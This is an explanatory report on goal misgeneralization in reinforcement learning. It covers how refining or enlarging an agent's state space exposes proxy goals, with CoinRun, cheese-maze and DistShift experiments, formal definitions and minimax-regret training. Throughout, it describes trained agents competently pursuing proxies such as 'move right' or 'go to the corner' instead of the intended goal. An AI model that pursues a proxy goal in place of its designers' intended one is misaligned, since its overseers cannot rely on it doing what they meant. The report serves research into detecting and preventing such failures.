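# Reinforcement-learning tests that refine or enlarge an agent's state space after it has learned a goal

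## What it means to refine or enlarge a trained agent's state space

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Designers use the reward to convey a goal, such as reaching an exit or collecting a coin. The agent encounters that goal only in the situations that training contains, where pursuing some other goal may earn just as much reward. In a family of experiments, most of them in small mazes and gridworlds, researchers train an agent in a simple setting, then introduce finer distinctions, new features or a larger world. They check whether the agent still pursues what the designer wanted or something that only coincided with it during training.

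### States, rewards and a five-cell corridor

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) use a small grid in which five open cells form a U around one blocked cell. The agent starts at the top left and the goal is at the top right, so the only path is down, right, right, up. The state is the agent's location, so there are five states.

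Suppose that moves never fail, that entering the goal cell earns 1 and ends the episode, and that everything else earns 0. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct path has a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and a policy that wastes two moves gets $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so an agent that maximises return learns to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. Textbook versions add complications. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot looking for a charging station receives a small penalty for each step and a penalty for hitting walls. In the slippery variant, the action "right" moves the robot right with probability 0.8 and up or down with probability 0.1 each.

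Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, separates three things that the corridor example doesn't distinguish: the state of the world, the observation the agent receives, and the agent's internal state, which its policy takes as input. All three coincide in a plain MDP, but they differ in most interesting environments. For example, an image of a door may fit many places in a building, each calling for a different action. The state space is the set of situations that the decision problem distinguishes, while the observation space is the set of inputs the agent can receive, which may reveal only part of the state. When observations are images, the agent often passes them through an encoder, a part of the network that compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers.

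### Refinement, enlargement and a mere change of frequency

Put a lamp in the corridor that may be on or off. Each of the five locations now splits in two, and the problem has ten states. This is refinement: a change that splits a situation formerly treated as one into several distinct ones. Vereecken and colleagues give the general form. A state abstraction $\phi$ maps detailed states to coarser ones, and $\phi_1$ is finer than $\phi_2$ when any two states that $\phi_1$ lumps together are also lumped together by $\phi_2$:

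$$\phi_1(s)=\phi_1(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_2(s)=\phi_2(s').$$

Forgetting the lamp takes the ten states back to five. Noticing it goes the other way.

Enlargement adds situations, features or regions that were absent or out of reach in training, such as by unblocking the sixth cell, building a second corridor, or putting an object of an unfamiliar kind on the floor. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, a philosophical paper on belief change, illustrates how this differs from refinement. Someone who has considered only whether Jan is on the left or on the right, and then separates left-libertarian from left-authoritarian, has refined an existing possibility. If they had considered only that Jan is liberal, centrist or conservative, and then thought of "leftist", they would have added a possibility that refines none of the old ones.

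The line between refining and enlarging a state space depends partly on how the states are described. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study how a decision-maker's options multiply on closer thought. They treat adding a wholly new option as splitting a catch-all, in effect "anything I haven't considered". An enlarged corridor can be described the same way, but the agent still has no training in the new cells, which is what matters for the experiments.

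Refining or enlarging a state space is different from changing how often familiar situations occur. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained one agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Both kinds of object, and the rule connecting them, were present from the start. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary weather-reporting system that moves from a place where temperatures average 10°C to one where they average 20°C. The thermometer reading is the same variable in both places. Shifts like these can expose a wrong goal, but they do so by changing the frequency of cases the agent could already have met.

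Varying a feature that was fixed throughout training seems to count as enlarging the state space. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, and when they moved the coin, the agent generally ran to the end anyway. A programmer's description of the game always included the coin's position, but training contained no examples of a coin in mid-level, so no reweighting of the training data could have supplied them.

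A refinement or enlargement of the state space is easy to miss when agents read pixels, because the format of their input need not change. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained and tested maze agents on images of 128 by 128 pixels. The training goals came in three colours and four shapes. The tests added a fourth colour and two more shapes, which doubled the number of possible objects from 12 to 24. This enlarged the set of situations the images showed but not the observation space in the narrow sense, because every test image was already a valid input during training.

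An experimenter therefore also can't tell from the input format which distinctions the agent draws. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts any representation that sharpens raw sensory input into objects or features as state abstraction. By that definition, a trained encoder already groups some inputs together before the test begins, in ways the experimenter didn't choose.

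### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

The difficulty appears in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent in mazes where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line, placed at random. They then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line, but no yellow line.

Describe each object by two numbers, colour (1 if yellow, otherwise 0) and shape (1 if a line, otherwise 0), and suppose that the agent behaves as if it valued objects by

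$$\hat r = w_c\cdot\text{colour} + w_s\cdot\text{shape}.$$

Every goal in training was a yellow line and earned a reward of 1, so training requires only that the color and shape weights satisfy $w_c + w_s = 1$. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy this, as do 0.1 and 0.9. So do 1.5 and −0.5, which would describe an agent that avoids lines unless they are yellow. In the test maze, the yellow gem is worth $w_c$ and the red line is worth $w_s$, so the agent goes for the gem exactly when $w_c$ exceeds one half. Further training on yellow lines adds no constraint on this choice, because the agent can score perfectly with either preference.

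Something settles it all the same, since the agent does go somewhere. Brown and Young have a simple account of what. In their model the value of an object is linear in its features, a matrix $S$ says how strongly each feature registers in learning, and training moves the weights the shortest distance onto the surface where the training goal has its proper value. That surface is the counterpart, in more dimensions, of the line $w_c + w_s = 1$. If the weights start at zero and the training goal has features $\phi^{(g)}$, another object with features $\phi'$ ends up with a value proportional to

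$$\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi^{(g)}\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose colour registers twice as strongly as shape, so that $S$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Then the yellow gem gets 4/5 and the red line gets 1/5. Swapping the two strengths reverses the preference. The reward is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how strongly the learner registers each feature.

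Two cautions apply. The first is that $w_c$ and $w_s$ are a way of summarising behaviour; nobody has to find them written anywhere in the network, and Brown and Young treat their own linear model as an assumption that suits objects built from separable features and may fail for goals with more tangled structure. The other is that two weights are really too few. "Red" and "gem" are features as well, and the formula above gave them a value of zero without any argument. With a weight for each, the agent prefers the gem when

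$$w_{\text{yellow}} + w_{\text{gem}} > w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{line}}.$$

Training ties together the weights for yellow and line but doesn't constrain the weights for red and gem. The test refines the state space by separating two features that had always come together, and enlarges it by adding a colour and a shape that no goal had before. An agent that picks the gem might strongly value yellow, or it might only have a mild aversion to red.

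### How much a refinement leaves open

More generally, suppose that training distinguishes $k$ situations and that each then splits into $m$. Training has fixed at most $k$ reward values, but the refined problem has $km$, so at least $k(m-1)$ remain free. The corridor with one lamp has ten values, five conditions and five free choices. With three independent lamps, each location splits into eight, and 35 of the 40 values are free.

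The old values do constrain the new ones, though only loosely. When Vereecken and colleagues build a coarse MDP out of a fine one, the reward of a coarse state is a weighted average of the rewards of the fine states inside it,

$$r_\phi(\bar\phi,a)=\sum_{s\in\phi^{-1}(\bar\phi)} w(s)\,r(s,a),$$

with weights that sum to one. Read from right to left this is a definition. An agent that has to refine a goal needs to read it from left to right, and there it has no unique solution. If a coarse state earned 1 on average and its two halves occurred equally often, the halves may be worth 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, or −3 and 5. If one half never occurred in training, its weight was zero, and the average carries no information about it at all.

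Refinement can also change what the agent is able to predict. In one example from Vereecken and colleagues, two fine states look identical in the coarse description, but the same action leads to different places from each, with a reward of 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Which state the agent is in depends on its previous action. To a learner that sees only the coarse state, the reward looks like noise. Refinement makes the reward predictable, so an agent that is still learning has a good reason to attend to the new distinction.

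Splitting does no harm if, for a given action, every fine state has the same reward as the coarse state that contains it. In that case $k$ values are enough, and the agent can copy each of them across. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) considers only abstractions that meet this condition. The corridor meets it if the lamp is decoration and fails it if the lamp shows whether the charger has power, but the five-state training data can't distinguish these cases. Whether the condition holds depends on what the designer wants, and an agent that copies its old values across assumes that it does.

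Linear structure is another such assumption. Brown and Young describe their 24 objects with ten weights, one for each colour and shape, instead of 24 independent values. Even so, training on one goal object fixes only one linear combination of the ten weights.

Decision theorists have studied the same gap for agents that can reflect. In London and Mohseni's main example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until each thinks harder about what "dividing it" could mean, and they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker the rind. Their reflection principle requires that the value someone now puts on a coarse option equal the value they expect it to have after refinement, averaged over the ways the refinement might come out. If dividing the orange is worth 5 and its two versions are equally likely, values of 10 and 0 satisfy the principle, as do 5 and 5. Here too, the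 coarse value fixes only the average of the refined values. London and Mohseni also prove that pausing to refine has positive expected value under fairly broad conditions. Their theorem applies to an agent that can stop, work out what it values and then choose again. A trained network with frozen weights has no such step, so its response to the new distinction is an accidental result of its earlier training.

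### What the agent may do, and when nobody can mark it wrong

An agent in a changed setting may still pursue the intended goal, which this report calls re-extension. It may instead competently pursue a proxy goal, a different goal that earned high reward in training because it coincided with the intended one. Or it may pursue nothing competently, which is a capability failure. To tell re-extension from proxy pursuit, the experimenter needs a distinguishing level, an environment in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Mazes that contain only yellow lines can't distinguish the two, however many the agent solves.

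These outcomes presuppose that somebody knows what the intended goal requires in the new setting. Often this is clear. A designer who says "get the coin" may never have pictured a coin in mid-level, but the instruction still applies there. The intended goal is less clear in the yellow line test. Langosco and colleagues report that their agent usually went for the gem, which they count as misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. Without that condition, the result shows a preference but no error, because neither the training reward nor anything the designer had said decided between colour and shape.

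Some alignment researchers call the general version of this problem model splintering, meaning that the concepts used to state a goal become ambiguous in a richer description of the world. This is a reason to distinguish gaps in the training data from gaps in the designer's intention. In CoinRun, the training data did not determine which goal the agent should learn, but the designer's intention was clear, so more varied training could in principle have closed the gap. In the gem maze, the intention did not determine the goal either, so somebody has to decide what the goal is before more data can help.

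### The 2022 definition: agents against devices

Langosco and colleagues first define goal misgeneralization informally, as occurring when an agent in a changed environment earns low reward because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a reward other than the intended one. "Capably" is hard to define because almost any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, so we need a way to tell when attributing a goal to an agent helps explain its behaviour.

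They borrow one from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, which compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. On one explanation an agent with some reward function $R$ produced it. On the other a device $d$ did, a policy that maps inputs to actions without aiming at anything. Each explanation is a mixture over many candidates, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

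$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories in the test environment. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the goals the agent may have been pursuing.

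To check that the definition sorts cases correctly, they computed both mixtures in a 20 by 20 gridworld. Each possible agent had one particular square as its goal and mostly took the best step towards it, with some random steps. Each possible device reacted only to the type of cell in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). The trajectories came from scripts written to imitate four kinds of policy, not from trained networks. The "misgeneralizing" script took the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be. The "capability failure" script moved at random for 50 steps unless it reached the one path it had memorised, which it then followed to the end. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation.

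| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, walks to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, walks to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The wandering policy is easy to tell apart from the other two. The policy that walks to the old place and the one that walks to the new place rightly get the same result, since both are clearly heading for a particular place. They can be told apart only by the reward.

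This works in a gridworld because the list of possible goals is short and obvious. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. The choice of which goals to list also matters once a state space has grown. An agent that visits every lit square in turn would fit none of the single-square goals well, and might be mistaken for a device. In the video-game experiments, Langosco and colleagues instead use their judgement to name a plausible proxy for each agent, and accept that another proxy might explain the same behaviour.

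### The 2026 definition: goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues mainly study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but their definition of an ambiguous training environment applies more generally. They describe the environment as a causal diagram of variables, some of which are decisions and one of which is the utility that training rewards. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if the two have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution used in training. For example, training only in mazes that contain one yellow line and nothing else is ambiguous between "reach yellow things" and "reach lines".

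Ambiguity is dangerous only if $\tilde U$ also diverges substantially from $U$, meaning that under some possible distribution every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. An agent then misgeneralizes if it is optimal for $U$ throughout training but, on new distributions, is optimal for $\tilde U$ and very bad for $U$. An impossibility lemma follows from these definitions. If a training method may output any agent that is fully capable on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the method may output an agent that misgeneralizes.

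The lemma nearly restates its premises, and its force depends on the first of them. Real training methods are not indifferent between all agents that score perfectly. Brown and Young's matrix $S$ describes one such bias, and a bias can favour the intended goal as easily as the proxy. So goal-environment ambiguity shows where training cannot guarantee the right goal, but only experiments can show how often the wrong one turns up. The standard of capability is also much stricter than the 2022 one, and few trained networks would meet it, because it requires optimal policies. Langosco and colleagues require only that the behaviour be better explained as an agent's than as a device's.

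The more serious restriction for this subject is that Friedl and colleagues let distributions change but keep the list of variables fixed. They assume that the agent's model and the real environment share the same variables, and they explicitly set aside cases where the variables differ. Their framework therefore covers colour and shape as variables that never varied independently in training, but not a distinction that the agent's model lacked and that the agent learns to make only later.

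### Did the representation change, and did reward continue?

That omission raises the first of two questions to ask about every experiment of this kind, which is whether the agent's own representation changed or only the environment it was shown. In Murphy's terms, the experimenter may have altered the world and the observations that come from it while leaving the encoder and the rule for updating the internal state as they were after training. The agent then has only its old distinctions to apply to the new setting. If its encoder discards shape, it can't tell a yellow gem from a yellow line, and saying that it "prefers colour" would be misleading because it has no shape information to disregard. In other designs, the agent itself acquires a new variable or moves into a bigger model, and the experimenter can ask what happens to a goal stated in the old terms. This is the more literal sense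 of refining an agent's state space, and an experiment that only changes the maze doesn't test it.

The second question is whether reward continued after the change. In a zero-shot test the agent gets no further training in the new setting, so its behaviour there shows how training happened to set the values it had left unconstrained. If reward continues, each rewarded visit to a new situation supplies one of those values. An agent that ends up at the intended goal may then have learned it afresh, and an early mistake may be a poor guide to where the agent will settle. Langosco and colleagues used zero-shot tests with fixed network weights in all but one of their experiments, so the agents in those tests had neither a new representation nor a new source of reward to correct them.

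## CoinRun and the cheese maze: a goal that was always in one place

The best-known experiments of this kind come from Langosco and colleagues, who used Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates a new level from every random seed. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. For the test, they moved it to a random spot within the agent's reach.

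Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. They consider this variety a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent has to learn skills that still work when the environment changes before it can use them for the wrong purpose. The other precondition is a proxy that tracks the reward throughout training. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. "Keep going right" is a very simple proxy, since the agent doesn't have to find the coin in the picture.

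The agent was a neural network that mapped the current image to an action, with no memory of earlier images. With memory, it could in principle have reached the end of the level, found no coin there and turned back to look for it.

### What moving the coin changes

Moving the coin refines the state space as well as enlarging it. During training, the right-hand end always had a coin close by, so standing there was one situation. In the test, that situation splits into two, one with a coin close by and one without.

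The test was zero-shot, so the same frozen encoder processed images in the same format, and the 10 points for the coin served only as a score for the experimenter. The agent might run past a coin because its encoder doesn't register coins in unfamiliar places, or because the encoder registers them but this doesn't affect where the agent goes. The CoinRun test alone can't distinguish these explanations, but later work on the maze agent partly does.

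### Missing the coin and failing to finish

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately to show that an agent that ran past the coin had the wrong goal and didn't just lack skill. A capability failure meant that the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and they measured how often this happened in the training environments. Misgeneralization meant that the agent missed the coin but reached the end, and they measured this on levels with randomly placed coins.

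The misgeneralization count is unlikely to include many failures caused by poor play, because an agent has to survive all the enemies and obstacles to be counted. If the unfamiliar coin positions had made the agent worse at the game, the count would have gone down. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which picks training levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible return, checks this more directly by also scoring each agent on the proxy goal.

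An agent that doesn't pursue the coin will still run into it sometimes, because the coin may lie on its path. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even when training included no randomly placed coins, the agent missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicts. The coin seems to have influenced the agent a little, so it is slightly too strong to say that the agent ignored it.

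They also trained a series of agents with random coins in some fraction of the training levels. With random coins in just 2% of levels, the agents misgeneralized far less often, and higher fractions helped further. (This is their one experiment that wasn't zero-shot, since some training levels already resembled the test.) The effect is surprisingly large given how little reward was at stake. Suppose a fraction $f$ of levels have a random coin and an agent that only runs right hits such a coin with probability $b$. Leaving aside deaths and discounting, this agent loses

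$$10f(1-b)$$

points per level compared with an agent that goes for the coin. At $f=0.02$, that is at most 0.2 points out of 10. In principle, a single distinguishing level is enough to make coin-seeking the better policy. The misgeneralization rate fell gradually as $f$ rose, however, so it seems to matter how often the agent meets such levels as well as whether it meets them at all.

### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

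These results also fit a different proxy from "move right": the agent may have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. The two proxies lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going. That supports "move right", though the space behind the wall was new to the agent, which may simply keep running when nothing blocks its way.

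Tests on the same levels showed a mismatch between the agent's actor and critic, which the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains on top of a shared encoder. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the reward still to come, which the algorithm uses during training to judge the actor's choices. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight past that point. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

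Calling the critic's high estimates a goal is a stretch, because the critic forecasts reward, and throughout training the end wall was a reliable sign that 10 points were close. But the disagreement between the critic and the actor matters for anyone who hopes to fix an agent by correcting its value estimates. The actor learned from the critic and still picked up a different cue, so even a critic with perfectly correct values might train an actor that misgeneralizes.

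### The cheese maze and its widening corner

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse starts in the bottom left corner and looks for a piece of cheese, which is again worth 10 points and ends the episode. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses a variant of the game, lists maze sizes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares and a time limit of 500 steps. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares.

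Following a suggestion by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random. The agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese. They then repeated the training with the cheese at a random spot within a square region in that corner, varying the region's side from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since "go to the corner" stops being a perfect proxy as soon as the region has more than one square. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), other researchers reused the design with regions of size 1 to 10 to test a reward model trained on a language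 model's preferences.

A few random coins had a large effect, while a wider cheese region had little. The two experiments don't use comparable scales, but part of the reason is probably that widening the region rules out only the crudest proxy. An agent that heads for the upper right and goes for the cheese once it is close will still do well on nearly every training level. With a region of side 5, the cheese is confined to 4% of the area of the largest mazes (in the smallest, the region covers the whole maze), so the mouse rarely has to choose between cheese and corner until it is near both. A random coin can lie anywhere along the level, so it also exposes this kind of mixed strategy.

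### An agent that goes both ways

Langosco and colleagues scripted a "misgeneralizing" gridworld policy that always walks to the old goal square, to match what they had seen in the maze agents. But at least one of those agents went to the old goal location less consistently than the scripted policy. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined it in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It was the network from the same project trained with cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

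They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. They also dropped mazes with cheese inside the old 5 by 5 region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "it goes to the corner" is a bad prediction for this agent in most of these mazes. The networks trained with regions of side 1 and 2 did behave as Langosco and colleagues describe, and didn't pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares.

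Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the agent's choice from the maze's layout using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict "cheese" | 71.4% |
| Straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% |
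| Steps from decision square to corner | 70.9% |
| The first three distances together | 82.4% |

The agent was more likely to get the cheese when any of the three useful distances was shorter. Using all three to predict the outcome gives a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese". Location also mattered in networks with more varied training. In all 13 networks with regions of side 3 to 15, the agent was less likely to get cheese that was further from the corner.

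Could one fixed set of preferences explain this? Suppose the agent values the cheese at $V_{\text{cheese}}$ and the corner at $V_{\text{corner}}$, and discounts both by $\gamma$ per step. It should then choose the cheese exactly when

$$d_{\text{cheese}} - d_{\text{corner}} < \frac{\ln (V_{\text{cheese}}/V_{\text{corner}})}{\ln(1/\gamma)},$$

where each $d$ is the number of steps from the decision square. This fits the data badly in several ways. Only steps should matter, yet the best single predictor in the table is a straight-line distance. A longer walk to the corner should make the cheese more attractive, but that distance was useless as a predictor on its own. And training used $\gamma = 0.999$, at which valuing the cheese just 10% more than the corner would justify a detour of about 95 extra steps, so distance should hardly have mattered.

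Peli, who co-wrote the paper, makes the argument about straight-line distance in an Alignment Forum post and suggests a different description, in which several learned heuristics influence the agent, each more strongly the more the situation resembles those in which training rewarded it. Cheese near both the mouse and the corner resembles training, so it attracts the mouse strongly. But Peli also describes a utility function that might fit the behaviour equally well, in which the agent gets some value on every turn for being near the corner and a bonus for touching the cheese, and doesn't account for the fact that touching the cheese ends the game. Peli doubts that this function would match the data in detail, but nobody had checked at the time.

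Some of the statistics are also unreliable, as Peli concedes. The number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it correlate at 0.89, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese did not reduce accuracy. The evidence for the effect of steps is stronger, because the researchers also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and this reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards it. Heat maps by monte m show that the agent always reached cheese inside the 5 by 5 patch used in training, as expected, and that its success had a clear, non-linear relationship with the cheese's distance from the corner.

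Even a mixture of two goals doesn't fully describe the agent's behavior, because in some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers admit that they had expected to find only those two goals and at first dismissed such cases as exceptions.

The usual labels fit the agent as a whole poorly, because it pursued the intended goal in most of the mazes that forced a choice and something else in the rest. It would be more accurate to apply the labels to an agent in a particular kind of maze and to report how the mazes were chosen, since the same network would score worse on a test with more distant cheese.

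### Whether the network registers the cheese

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network, which helps answer whether the encoder represented cheese in unfamiliar places. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers. In 11 of them, the active area followed the cheese around the maze, including to places where it had never appeared in training.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could also often steer the mouse to a chosen region by raising one number out of 32,768, though this worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner.

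So the network still represented at least some information about the cheese when it was in positions not seen in training, without any change to the encoder. When the agent passed up the cheese, the fault was probably in how the rest of the network used that information. But in a stricter version of the swapping test, the difference between the two conditions was smaller than Mini and colleagues expected. The network they studied had also needed to find cheese within a 5 by 5 region during training. A network trained with the cheese in a single square would not have needed to look for it, and may register it much less well.

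*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, suggests another explanation, that specific channels may not be robust to unfamiliar mazes. If so, the agent sometimes goes to the corner because it has partly lost track of the cheese, and the failure would be as much in its perception as in its goals. Its behaviour would still look like competent pursuit of the corner.

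### DistShift, where the rule is readable

Researchers had to infer the maze agent's rule from thousands of runs and from edits to its network. A case study in a simpler gridworld avoids this by training an agent whose rule can be read directly. The study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), and Marton presents it again in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026). It uses DistShift, an environment from the MiniGrid collection in which the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal. During training, the lava and the goal stay in fixed positions, with the goal in the top right corner.

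The agent's policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each question is whether a certain kind of object occupies a certain square in the agent's 3 by 3 view. Marton's method, SYMPOL, trains the tree itself, so a researcher can read the exact rule the agent follows. Other methods often train a neural network and then fit a tree to imitate it, but the tree may not behave like the network.

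The tree did well in training conditions, with an average reward of 0.939 against 0.951 for an ordinary neural network. But its rule was to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava. Marton could see from this that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The neural-network policies failed in the same way, but a reader could not have predicted this from their weights.

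The evidence fits capability failure better than goal misgeneralization, Marton's term for this result. The CoinRun agent finished its levels and the maze agent navigated to the corner, while this agent stopped making progress. A tree that uses only the neighbouring squares is also closer to a device than to an agent in Langosco and colleagues' sense, which makes it less apt to say that it was competently pursuing "follow the wall". When the goal is outside those nine squares, the agent can't see where it is, so even an agent with the right goal could only search for it.

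Marton then retrained the tree on levels with the goal and lava in random positions. The new tree avoided lava and walls, recognised the goal and stepped into it, and solved the randomised levels that the first tree had failed to solve.

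## Choosing training levels by regret so that the goal and its proxy come apart

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels made misgeneralization much rarer, but Langosco and colleagues knew what to vary because they had set up the proxy themselves. A designer who doesn't know the proxy can't write the levels that would expose it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues use a search program, called the adversary, to find levels where the agent has high regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets. An agent that pursues a proxy at the expense of the intended goal has high regret wherever the two diverge, so the search should find those levels without anyone having to identify the proxy.

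### When a level counts as distinguishing

Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. The regret is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Given an intended goal $R$ and a proxy $\tilde R$, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ is also optimal for $R$. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ falls more than $C$ short of the best return under $R$. With the cheese in the corner of a maze, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. With the cheese elsewhere, a mouse can do optimally on the proxy by going to the corner and staying there until time runs out. The definition requires only one such policy because another mouse might visit the corner and then fetch the cheese, which is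 just as good for the proxy.

In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case has $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1. If $\alpha$ is exactly 0, every distinguishing level in deployment is new, so the shift enlarges the state space. If $\alpha$ is above 0, deployment may or may not contain new kinds of level. In the main experiments it doesn't, because the same generator produces the distinguishing levels for training and testing, and the shift only makes them more common.

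### Average return against worst-case regret

Ordinary training looks for a policy with the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax expected regret instead looks for a policy whose regret is as small as possible on the distribution $\Lambda$ that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, and that ignoring the cheese there costs the full 1 unit. An agent that always goes to the corner and is otherwise perfect has an average loss of

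$$\tfrac{1}{1000}\times 1 = 0.001.$$

If training gets within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop at this agent, even though the agent's regret on the distinguishing level is 1. If only one level in a million were distinguishing, the average loss would drop to 0.000001, but the regret on those levels would still be 1.

The first theorem generalises the left-hand side of this comparison. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may produce any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one of those policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return for the intended goal. The proof constructs a policy that, in each $C$-distinguishing level, acts optimally for the proxy but loses more than $C$ in return on the intended goal. In every other level,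 it pursues the proxy in any optimal way. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

Like the impossibility lemma of Friedl and colleagues, this establishes only that a bad outcome is possible, since it leaves out the learner's biases.

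According to the second theorem, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy sees the whole level and can follow the best behaviour for each one. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$. Its regret in deployment can't be higher, because the deployment distribution is one the adversary could have picked. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the guarantee holds for every proxy.

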